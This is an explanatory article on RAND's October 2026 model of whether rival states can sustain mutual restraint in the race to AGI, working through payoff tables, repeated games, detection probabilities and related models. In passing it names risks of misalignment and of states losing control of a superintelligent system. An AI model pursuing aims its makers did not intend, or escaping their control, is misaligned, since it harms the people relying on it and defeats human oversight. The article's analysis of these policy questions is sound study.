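# RAND's model of when rivals in the race to AGI would hold back

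## The study and the game theory behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Technology companies around the world are trying to build it, and governments increasingly treat the effort as a contest between states. The first state to build AGI may gain markets, military strength and a large say in the rules that others live under. But rushing may make a catastrophe more likely, and the harm might spread beyond the state that caused it. Two rivals could therefore both prefer a slower pace but keep racing because neither can be sure the other would slow down.

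In October 2026 RAND published *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a study of this predicament by the economist Tobias Sytsma and the mathematician Alvin Moon. RAND is an American non-profit organisation that does research for policymakers. It began the study on its own initiative and paid for it with income from operations, unrestricted gifts and distributions from its long-term investment fund.

Sytsma and Moon ask when rival states could sustain mutual restraint, meaning that both keep to an agreed limit on AGI development, even though neither can directly observe whether the other complies. They use a mathematical model to identify conditions under which restraint can last. They do not forecast whether any particular pair of governments will hold back.

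The model has two stages. In the first, each state decides how far to extend oversight of its own AI companies beyond what it needs for domestic reasons unrelated to a rival. Domestic oversight covers a state's means of seeing and controlling what its own industry does, such as registers of computing power, licences, audits and incident reports.

After that, the states play repeated rounds until AGI arrives, which ends the game. In each round, a state can comply with the agreed limit, race openly at full speed, or defect covertly by claiming to comply while developing faster than agreed. Because a state chooses oversight before these rounds begin, it has to consider how both it and its rival might later be tempted to exceed the limit.

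Sytsma and Moon report four findings. Domestic oversight can make international restraint possible, because a state that cannot monitor its own AI industry cannot prove that it is complying. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but only detection deters positional defection, which is cheating to reach AGI first. Verification, or checking that another state complies, becomes less effective as AGI seems more imminent. Restraint may fail even when both rivals would prefer it, if one doubts that the other will make its actions verifiable.

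The paper also makes four recommendations. States should treat domestic AI governance as part of their security architecture, not only as regulation. They should invest in verification technologies that do not expose sensitive information, such as confidential computing (hardware that shields data even while processing it). They should develop post-AGI instruments before they need them. These are rewards or penalties that take effect after AGI arrives and depend on conduct before it. Finally, states should consider making it easier for a rival to build oversight, through technical assistance or shared monitoring platforms.

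### Payoffs, dilemmas and coordination

These results rely on a few ideas from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. A payoff is a number showing how much a player values an outcome, counting everything that matters to the player, such as wealth, security and the risk of disaster. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide once, at the same moment, whether to hold back or race. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

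| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the table, if B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

The outcome in which both states race is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice. Such an outcome is stable, but it need not be good for anyone. A state that stopped racing on its own would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. The outcome in which both hold back is not a Nash equilibrium, because either state could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing while the other held back.

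A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The exact numbers are arbitrary, and for a single decision only their order matters. Defecting alone must have the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone.

The prisoner's dilemma itself came out of RAND. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), RAND recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to think about military strategy. In early 1950 two of them, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. In it, a prosecutor offers two suspects in separate cells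 the same bargain. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

Recent models of the AI race often start from the prisoner's dilemma. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), begins with a one-off version between the United States and China, in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, and then adds repetition. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) contains a game in which two governments each decide, at a public review date, whether to pause or advance their AI programmes. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the other does, though both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual advance. The most a government will pay for verification is the difference between its payoffs in those two outcomes, which in the table above is 3 − 1 =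 2.

The game changes if the lone racer's payoff falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because a state has come to think that racing alone for AGI would probably end in disaster. A now does best to hold back if its rival holds back (3 against 2), but still does best to race if its rival races (1 against 0). This is a coordination game, also called a stag hunt, assurance game or trust dilemma. It has two Nash equilibria, one where both states hold back and one where both race, and both states prefer the first.

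Two states can both prefer mutual restraint and still fail to reach it. With these numbers, a state expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If it puts that chance below 50 percent, it will race, even if it wants mutual restraint and knows its rival does too.

Whether reassurance is enough depends on which of the two games rivals are in. In a coordination game, convincing evidence that the other side will hold back is a reason to do the same. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma it is not, because each side does best by racing while its rival holds back. Rivals in that game will hold back only if there is also a penalty for cheating.

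### Repetition and the last round

Repeated play can discourage cheating. In a repeated game, the players face the same choice each round and can respond to what happened before. A state that races today may gain at first but lose later if its rival responds by racing too.

The simplest threat of this sort is the grim trigger. Both states hold back as long as neither has ever raced. If either races, both race in every round from then on. The threat is believable because once a state expects the other to race in every round, its own best response is to race too.

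Whether the threat of punishment works depends on how the game ends. Suppose both states know there will be exactly ten rounds. In round ten, neither can be punished later, so they face the one-off dilemma and both race. Both can foresee this in round nine, so holding back then brings no later benefit, and they race in that round too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round, so both states race from the start. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

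This reasoning fails at its first step if any round might be the last but none is certain to be, because the states then never know that punishment is impossible. Their choices depend instead on how likely another round is, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "shadow of the future".

The arrival chance, h, is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round and ends the game. The states collect the table's payoffs in every round they play. If h is 10 per cent, the game lasts ten rounds on average, so two states that always hold back can each expect 10 × 3 = 30. A state that races at once gets 5 in the first round. There is a 90 per cent chance of a second round, and from then on the state gets 1 per round, which adds 9 on average. Racing at once is therefore worth 14 in total, so the grim trigger easily deters it.

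If h is 60 per cent, steady restraint is worth only 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5, while cheating is worth about 5.7. The threat is exactly as harsh as before, but there is too little future left for it to bite. In general, restraint pays as long as

3/h ≥ 5 + (1 − h)/h,

which simplifies to h ≤ 1/2.

Much of this was already known at RAND in the early 1950s. Flood showed a draft of the report on the 1950 experiment to John Nash, after whom the Nash equilibrium is named, and printed ten sentences of Nash's comments as a footnote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash distinguished a fixed number of rounds from an indefinite one, described the strategy now called grim trigger, and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

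Repetition makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. Racing in every round remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, as do many mixtures of racing and restraint. The mathematics does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach, so they still have to find the cooperative one, much as they do in a coordination game.

Uncertainty about the last round isn't always enough to sustain cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Becker and Cudd observed that backward induction can start without a fixed final date if the players know in advance how the chance of another round will change, and if that chance stays very low from some point on. Each player then does better by defecting from that point, and because both can foresee this, cooperation unravels in the earlier rounds too.

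The proof by backward induction that a known end destroys cooperation is sound, but it makes strict assumptions about the players. Each must be rational, be certain that the other is rational, and be certain that the other is certain of it. Each must also keep believing all this after a long run of cooperation that a rational player would supposedly never have begun. Real people behave in long games of fixed length much as they do in games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

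The race to AGI also differs from the textbook game in two ways. First, the textbook game has no special payoff at the end, but the arrival of AGI brings the largest payoff of all, so states must weigh the size of that prize as well as the payoffs from earlier rounds. Second, the grim trigger as described assumes that each state sees what the other did in the previous round, and a state cannot punish cheating it does not detect. Sytsma and Moon build their model around this problem, so they include covert defection as a separate option.

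### What such a model can establish

A game-theoretic model proves what follows from its assumptions about the players, their options, their payoffs and what they know, just as the 50 per cent limit followed from the four numbers in the table. It can also show which way a conclusion moves when an assumption changes, which is often more useful. For example, raising the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 6 lowers the highest arrival chance at which the grim trigger still works from 50 to 40 per cent. No data are needed to conclude that the more a state hopes to gain by cheating, the further away AGI must seem for the threat to hold it back.

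The model's numbers have to come from data, because algebra can't show how much a government values reaching AGI first or how near it believes AGI to be. The results also depend on simplifications. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), which presents an earlier RAND model of the race, lists many of its own. It treats the two countries as identical, with the same information and the same view of the risks. It also keeps the chance of AGI arriving the same in every round, assumes that governments guide what firms do, and leaves out third states. Changing any of these could change the strategies that the countries choose. For instance, if a latecomer can profit from the leader's work, arriving first is worth less, and the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

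The same division applies to the October 2026 findings. A model can show that restraint depends on oversight at home, given that a state without such oversight has no way to prove its compliance, but engineers and inspectors would have to determine whether a register of chips and data centres would expose a hidden project. A model can also show that a state has a reason not to cause a catastrophe it expects to share in, but only evidence about a real state's leaders can settle how much they fear that catastrophe.

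## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Two states are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would gain more from racing alone than from both holding back, and in a coordination game if each would gain less. In RAND's 2025 report, Abraham and colleagues express both payoffs in terms of four quantities, then derive what a government would have to believe to be in each game.

### Four quantities that decide the game

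In the model, two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that shifts resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and that country receives A. The other receives B, the value of adopting its rival's AGI. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is below 50 per cent. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the dangers of acceleration, such as misuse of the technology, loss of control over it, or a war between great powers.

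Holding back in this model doesn't mean stopping. AGI arrives whatever the countries do, and restraint only makes its arrival safer.

If both keep to the baseline, each can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other gives what it gains by breaking ranks:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of arriving first by 0.5 − x, and arriving first instead of second is worth A − B. The racing gain is the product of the two, (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the racing gain exceeds c and a coordination game if it is smaller than c.

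Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. The racing gain is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and the payoffs depend on c as follows.

| A country's expected payoff | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 4 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 3.4 | 2.4 |

With c = 1, a country gets 6.6 if it accelerates alone and 6 if both hold back, so both accelerate and each ends up with 5. With c = 2, accelerating alone yields only 5.6, so a country that expects its rival to hold back does best to hold back too.

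Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in both columns, however large c becomes. If the rival accelerates, a country incurs c even if it holds back. Matching the rival's pace raises its chance of arriving first from 30 to 50 per cent and, in this model, adds nothing to the danger, so it gains 1.6. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn found similar reasoning in a model of competing firms, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Their firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the conditions that produce this behaviour the "suicide region".

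Fear of catastrophe still helps, because it lowers the confidence that restraint requires. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability π. Given the payoffs above, holding back is the better choice when

π > (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

The right-hand side is the racing gain divided by the cost of catastrophe, c. With c = 2, the country must be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. The threshold falls to 40 per cent with c = 4 and 10 per cent with c = 16. With c = 1 the formula gives 160 per cent, so no assurance is enough, which makes this case a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the argument over which game the rivals are playing is about the size of this ratio.

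Policy could also change the ratio. Only the difference between A and B matters, so a promise to share the benefits of AGI works as well as a smaller prize, provided the country that expects to come second believes the promise. If B rises from 2 to 6, the racing gain halves to 0.8, and even c = 1 is enough for a coordination game.

How much a country loses by going slower is partly an empirical question. In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put Chinese AI six to seven months behind American AI, and estimated that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones closely. Chinese laboratories learn from American models, copy proven efficiency gains and pick up published ideas. If the leader slows down, its followers have less to copy and slow down too, so the leader gives up less than it might fear. For the United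 States, this means a higher x. At x = 0.45, the racing gain in the example falls to 0.4. The comparison is rough, since RAND's countries start level, and ChinaTalk still expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead under limits on computing power.

### Restraint over many rounds

A single choice poorly represents a race that lasts years, so Abraham and colleagues also model the race in rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, so it arrives with probability h = 1 − p. Until AGI arrives, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each earns C if both keep to the baseline and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it earns F and the other earns E.

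In the simpler version, each country picks a pace and sticks to it until AGI arrives. The expected number of rounds before arrival is p/(1 − p), so a country's total is its payoff at arrival plus that many interim returns. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

(1 − p)[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < p(C − F).

Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because interim returns then weigh more. That is true if the baseline pays more than accelerating alone before AGI arrives (C > F). But accelerating alone may well pay more, since the country with the stronger models can sell and use them. In that case the conclusion reverses, because the profits come before AGI and the catastrophe comes with it, so a distant catastrophe does little to offset the profits. With c = 2, C = 1 and F = 1.5, restraint holds only if p is below about 0.44, which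 means that AGI must be more likely than not to arrive in any given round.

In the other version, the countries can respond to each other's moves, and both follow the grim trigger. A country that always holds back can expect

0.5A + 0.5B + [p/(1 − p)]C.

A country that cheats faces two possibilities. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives in that same round, while the cheat still has its head start. With probability p, it earns F for one round and then lives with mutual acceleration, which brings D per round and a dangerous AGI at the end. Comparing the two plans and cancelling common terms leaves the condition for restraint:

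c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what the cheating country gives up. The country loses the safe arrival of AGI, worth c, because once both countries are accelerating, AGI will be dangerous whenever it comes. It also loses the difference between the interim returns of peace and those of a race. The right side is what the country gains, which is the racing gain if AGI arrives at once and otherwise a single round at F instead of D.

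This example keeps A, B and x as before and sets c = 1, C = 1, D = 0.8 and F = 1.5. If p = 0.9, the left side is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 and the right side is 0.16 + 0.63 = 0.79, so restraint holds easily. If p = 0.3, the left side is about 1.09 and the right side is 1.12 + 0.21 = 1.33, so restraint fails. Restraint stops holding when p falls below about 0.47, which means an arrival chance above about 53 per cent per round.

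Since c is smaller than the racing gain of 1.6, the one-off version of this game is a prisoner's dilemma, and only the threat of retaliation makes the rivals hold back. If c is 2 instead, the condition holds at every value of p, because the right side never exceeds 1.6. In this example, the nearness of AGI undermines the grim trigger only between rivals who fear catastrophe less than they value the head start.

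### What the model leaves out

Besides equal payoffs, complete information and a constant arrival chance, Abraham and colleagues list several less obvious simplifications. The model has the two countries move simultaneously, but real governments watch and react. It keeps the cost of catastrophe the same whatever the size of the prize, though a more powerful AGI might be worth more and do more harm. It treats building AGI and spreading it through an economy as one activity, while the United States may care more about frontier models and China more about wide adoption. It also assumes that acceleration always improves a country's chances, but a hasty programme might cause accidents and a public backlash that slow it down.

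The model subtracts the same c whether one country accelerates or both do, and this simplification matters more than its place in the list suggests. If one accelerating country instead lowered everyone's payoff by 1 but two lowered it by 3, accelerating alone would still bring 6.6 and joint restraint would still bring 6. But a country facing an accelerating rival would get 3.4 by holding back and only 3 by accelerating too. Each country would therefore do better by doing the opposite of its rival. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

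In a September 2026 newspaper column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth argued that Chicken fits the AI race better than the prisoner's dilemma because it better captures the danger of losing control. Rational players who repeat a prisoner's dilemma can reach stability, as the Cold War powers did through deterrence, but Kluth sees nothing stable about AI. Abraham and colleagues consider Chicken in an appendix and find it unrealistic. In their model, it arises only if the slower country is more likely to arrive first and either second place is worth more than first or haste does the world more good than harm. That conclusion depends on c being fixed. If the danger grows steeply with each country that joins the race, Chicken can arise without these conditions. This isn't reassuring, because each country then has a reason to look reckless in the hope that the other will back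 down.

The model's assumption of equal payoffs is also doubtful. In the model, joint restraint gives each country an even chance of reaching AGI first, but a real agreement might keep the countries in their current order. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that China will not accept limits that leave it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. A country that restraint would keep in second place has more to gain from defecting than RAND's symmetric model allows.

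In the model of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, each additional firm leads all the others to spend a larger share of their resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. More hopefully, they also found that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. A model in which firms choose simultaneously between only two speeds can't capture this response.

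RAND's October 2026 study addresses some of these limits. It accounts for covert defection, the nearness of AGI, and differences in what it costs states to make their AI industries transparent. The higher of these costs determines whether restraint is feasible. The model still includes only states as players, so it cannot represent a firm that defies its own government.

### Sabotage and first strikes

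Rivals can sabotage each other's programmes as well as choose their own speed. In the mutual-sabotage game that opens Root's RAND paper, economic growth would be highest if both countries cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other.

In both RAND models, rivals tend towards conflict when the shared danger is small and can cooperate when it is large, so the models differ less than they seem to. Root's first version is about growth and contains no shared catastrophe. Only the final version adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend), and cooperation against proliferation then becomes possible.

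Abraham and colleagues find that repeated play makes restraint easier, but Root finds that it makes the rivalry worse. Root also finds that the rivalry worsens when the model includes pre-emptive strikes or "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how such weapons might come about. Once one side has automated AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, and the leader could then interfere with its rivals' programmes and develop weapons they cannot counter.

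The disagreement likely arises because the grim trigger depends on a cheated country being able to retaliate in the next round. If a breakthrough or a first strike can disarm that country, its rival may have no retaliation to fear, and each round becomes another opportunity to strike first.

The threat of sabotage can also discourage states from racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under this proposal, states don't bid for sole dominance in AI because they expect their rivals to sabotage the project. Sabotage is therefore a punishment that states hold in reserve for a rival that races, whereas in Root's opening game it is each side's better choice whatever the other does.

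This kind of deterrence depends on a believable threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not believable because neither the United States nor China could carry out the necessary attack without using nuclear weapons. If that is right, sabotage makes the rivals trust each other less and does little to restrain them.

### When nobody has to build it

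Several authors reject the prisoner's dilemma altogether. Most of them write about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, and some assume that states can choose not to build it.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, starts from the option of not building. If neither side builds, both get zero. If only one side builds, either it wins or it loses control of its AI, which dooms everyone. If victory is worth 1 and doom −9, a lone builder's expected payoff is (1 − q) − 9q, where q is the chance of doom. This is positive when q is below 10 per cent, and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10 per cent, a state that trusts its rival to abstain would rather abstain too.

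The essay partly replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that restraint is hopeless unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent, because a state that loses the race to AGI can't retaliate afterwards. The algebra supports 50 per cent only if doom is no worse than victory is good. How bad it is to lose doesn't affect the 10 per cent crossover, which comes from comparing a solo victory with nothing happening.

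Ash's worry still matters, because the worse it is to lose, the more confident a state must be that its rival will abstain before abstaining itself. Suppose q is 20 per cent, which makes the game a coordination game. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should abstain once it is 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, it has to be 62 per cent sure. Fear of defeat can't turn this coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make the cooperative outcome harder to reach.

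The payoff of zero for building nothing is also open to dispute. One reader of the essay pointed out that a leader might see superintelligence as a way to escape ageing and death, and would then count waiting as a loss. If leaders value a world without superintelligence at minus half the value of a victory, the crossover rises from 10 to 15 per cent. A third country that would build it anyway would have a similar effect. RAND's model takes the opposite extreme, assuming that AGI is certain and that restraint affects only its safety.

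*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It accepts the two premises behind most arguments for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive, but argues that they also make racing dangerous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it, if that state lost control. Whoever controlled such a system at home could overpower every check on their authority, so a democracy that won the race might cease to be a democracy.

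A state that cares most about survival would therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected its rival to do so. Katzke and Futerman call this coordination game a trust dilemma. They add that verification needn't be perfect, because both states do so much better if they cooperate than if they race.

The paper is less clear about how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back. Its sample payoffs don't match the game described in the text, because they make cooperation the best choice whatever the rival does. Swapping the two payoffs for one-sided cheating fixes this, and a state then needs to be only 11 per cent sure of its rival. But an example in the same paper requires much more confidence. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it abstains, it sees a 20 per cent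 chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers equally disastrous. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

Both figures come from the same reasoning but use different estimates of how dangerous racing is for the racer. To hold back, a state that thinks only of survival needs a level of confidence equal to 100 per cent minus its own risk of ruin if it builds AGI. Weak verification is enough only if that risk is very high. Katzke and Futerman describe three dangers that may raise it well above 10 per cent, but they don't estimate by how much.

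RAND's argument depends heavily on the premise that states put survival first. A state that wants only to be safe gains nothing by being the only one to build AGI, so the premise removes the gain from racing. A government that wants dominance for its own sake, or for the good it expects to do with it, may still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) accepts that the case for racing has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner gains, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. The second point fits poorly with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player takes the other's choice as given. If acceleration by one country reliably provokes acceleration by the other, neither can race alone. In the RAND example with c = 1, each country then gets 6 from holding back and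 5 from racing, so holding back is better.

### A leader and a laggard

Most of these models treat the rivals as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one of them be ahead. The paper comes from researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, the Future of Life Institute and several other institutions. The Future of Life Institute has a stake in the answer because it published a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be safe.

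Each state either pauses or races. As in RAND's model, one of them always wins, and a "pause" means giving up speed for maximum safety. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The harm from a catastrophe, K, may be greater than 1, so losing control can be worse than winning is good.

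Two thresholds govern each state's choice. It pauses alongside a pausing rival if

K ≥ [W/(1 − s)](1 − e^(−b))r − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

K ≥ [sW/(1 − s)](e^b − 1)r − 1.

Here s is the chance (0.85) that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and r is the rival's chance of winning when both choose the same policy. The speed gained by racing, b, equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

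Suppose that the winner takes all (W = 1), uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1) and the rivals are level. The thresholds for K are then about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Preemption, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a coordination game, called Trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, a situation called Safe Harmony.

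RAND's model has no counterpart to Safe Harmony because it assumes that both countries lose c if either accelerates, even if the careful one arrives first. In the Leuven model, the danger depends only on the winner's conduct. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins, everyone is safe. If K is large enough, that chance is worth more to the state than the even chance of victory it would have if it also raced.

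The thresholds fall when there is less to gain from racing. If σ doubles to 0.2, luck matters more relative to speed, and the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

The incentives also change when one rival has a lead. A leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning when both choose the same policy would gain little by racing and would put a likely victory at risk, so it pauses even against a racing laggard once K passes about 1.4. The laggard won't pause until K passes about 3.6, because racing is its best chance of winning. Between those values the leader pauses and the laggard races, a situation called Subversion.

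The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applied this to a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wants the United States to slow down and also to widen its lead over China by restricting chips. The newspaper objected that in the Leuven model Subversion ends when the laggard fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support this objection, since a wider gap raises the laggard's threshold and makes it even less willing to stop. But it also makes the sprint less likely to succeed. If the leader's chance at equal pace rises from 88 to 95 per cent, the laggard's chance of overtaking a paused leader falls from 38 to 18 per cent. Chip restrictions therefore won't persuade a laggard to hold back, though they may make it less dangerous for the leader to pause alone.

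Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are moving towards the region where a mutual pause is rational. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This shows growing concern, but that is not enough in the model, because K is the cost of catastrophe relative to the value of winning, and the value of winning may have grown as well. President Donald Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A government that believes this sets W close to 1, where a pause is hardest to justify.

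In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the website Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) call mutual restraint the rational choice for both the United States and China. How bad a catastrophe must be for that to hold depends on what "rational" means. By the Leuven thresholds, evenly matched rivals need only rate a catastrophe as 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good if restraint has to be rational for a state that trusts its rival to do the same, but almost nine times as bad if it has to be rational whatever the rival does. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Such checks matter if restraint depends on trust, since a state that would hold back in any case doesn't need to know what its rival is doing.

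## When secret cheating pays

In RAND's October 2026 model, neither state can directly observe whether the other is complying. A state can break the agreement by racing openly or defecting covertly. Racing openly alerts the rival, which can start racing in the next round. A state that defects covertly may have to go more slowly because it must hide its chips, electricity use and staff, but its rival holds back in the meantime. The detection probability, q, is the chance that the rival finds out in time to respond.

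### The condition for compliance

Suppose covert defection brings a gain G, mainly a better chance of reaching AGI first. It also makes a catastrophe more likely, which costs the cheat an expected H, because the disaster would hit the cheat too. If the rival detects the cheating, the cheat loses a further L through punishment in later rounds. (These symbols and the numbers below are a simplified illustration, not RAND's own equations.) On average, cheating is worth

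G − H − qL

more than complying. Compliance pays when this is zero or less, that is, when

q ≥ (G − H)/L.

| | G | H | L | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating adds to a shared danger | 3 | 1 | 9 | 22% |
| Cheating adds no danger | 3 | 0 | 9 | 33% |
| The danger cancels the gain | 3 | 3 | 9 | none |
| No added danger, mild punishment | 3 | 0 | 2 | over 100%, so impossible |

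Detection can deter a state from cheating even when it is far from certain, as long as the punishment is large compared with what the state stands to gain. If the punishment is smaller than the net gain, even certain detection won't deter it. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle 1960), a Cold War study from RAND, argues that the risk of detection may not deter a potential violator who doesn't also fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains.

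Much of L can come from the end of cooperation. In the first repeated game above, with an arrival chance of 10 per cent, two states that always hold back can each expect 30, and two that always race can each expect 10. Cheating for one round gains a state 5 − 3 = 2. If the rival detects it, the game has a 90 per cent chance of continuing, in which case the cheating state loses 20 in future payoffs, so L is 18. A detection probability of 11 per cent is therefore enough to deter cheating. L shrinks as AGI gets nearer, because fewer rounds remain for punishment.

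The condition takes for granted that nobody punishes an innocent state. If monitoring wrongly accuses a complying state with probability f, compliance has an expected cost of fL, and the condition becomes

q − f ≥ (G − H)/L.

With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, deterrence in the table's first case requires a detection probability of 32 per cent instead of 22. Punishment deters cheating only to the extent that cheating makes punishment more likely. The sabotage in Root's opening game deters nobody, because states that comply suffer it as much as states that cheat.

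*Agreements Have a Clock* works through a game with the same structure, in which two governments have agreed to pause. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond, and 1.0 if both race, which is what happens if the rival discovers the cheating in time. Undetected cheating raises a government's payoff by 0.7 (3.2 − 2.5), and being detected lowers the cheat's payoff by 2.2 (3.2 − 1.0), so complying has the higher expected payoff if the probability of detection is at least 32 per cent. These payoffs are illustrative, not estimates of what any government wants.

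A government would be unwise to settle for the minimum detection probability of 32 per cent. At that level its rival is indifferent between complying and cheating, and a rival that cheats has a 68 per cent chance of going undetected. A government that wants to be reasonably sure of stopping cheating, rather than just making it unprofitable, needs better monitoring. Keeping the rival's chance of going undetected below 10 per cent requires a detection probability above 90 per cent.

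### Shared catastrophe and the wish to be first

A country gains less from cheating when it shares the danger that cheating creates. In the pause game, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries comply, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. If a lone advance added no danger, its value would rise from 3.2 to 3.7, and the probability of detection needed to deter it would rise from 32 to 44 per cent. If a lone advance carried a 34 per cent chance of catastrophe, its value would fall to 2.5, the same as compliance, and the agreement would hold without monitoring.

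*The Selfish Moratorium* depends on this last possibility. Like the Leuven model, it allows the harm from losing control to exceed the benefit of winning, so even a state that cares only about itself may hold back.

RAND's finding is more guarded. Such fear isn't enough to stop positional defection, which means cheating to reach AGI first. If AGI is coming in any case, a state could secretly use more chips than agreed while taking the same precautions as before. That would change who reaches AGI first without making its arrival much more dangerous, so H would be close to zero and G would still be large.

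A cheat may even believe that it is making the world safer, because it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. H is then negative, and with H = −1 the detection probability needed to deter cheating in the table's first case rises from 22 to 44 per cent. Leaders who are very afraid of AGI may therefore be hard to deter if they fear it in someone else's hands.

The rivals may also disagree about the danger. If one puts H at 1 and the other at 0, monitoring of the second rival has to reach 33 per cent. An agreement therefore needs enough detection to restrain the less fearful state, however frightened the other is.

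### Punishments that a rival would carry out

Ikle distinguished four consequences of a detected violation. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may respond politically, and it may also take military measures, either to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement or to go further.

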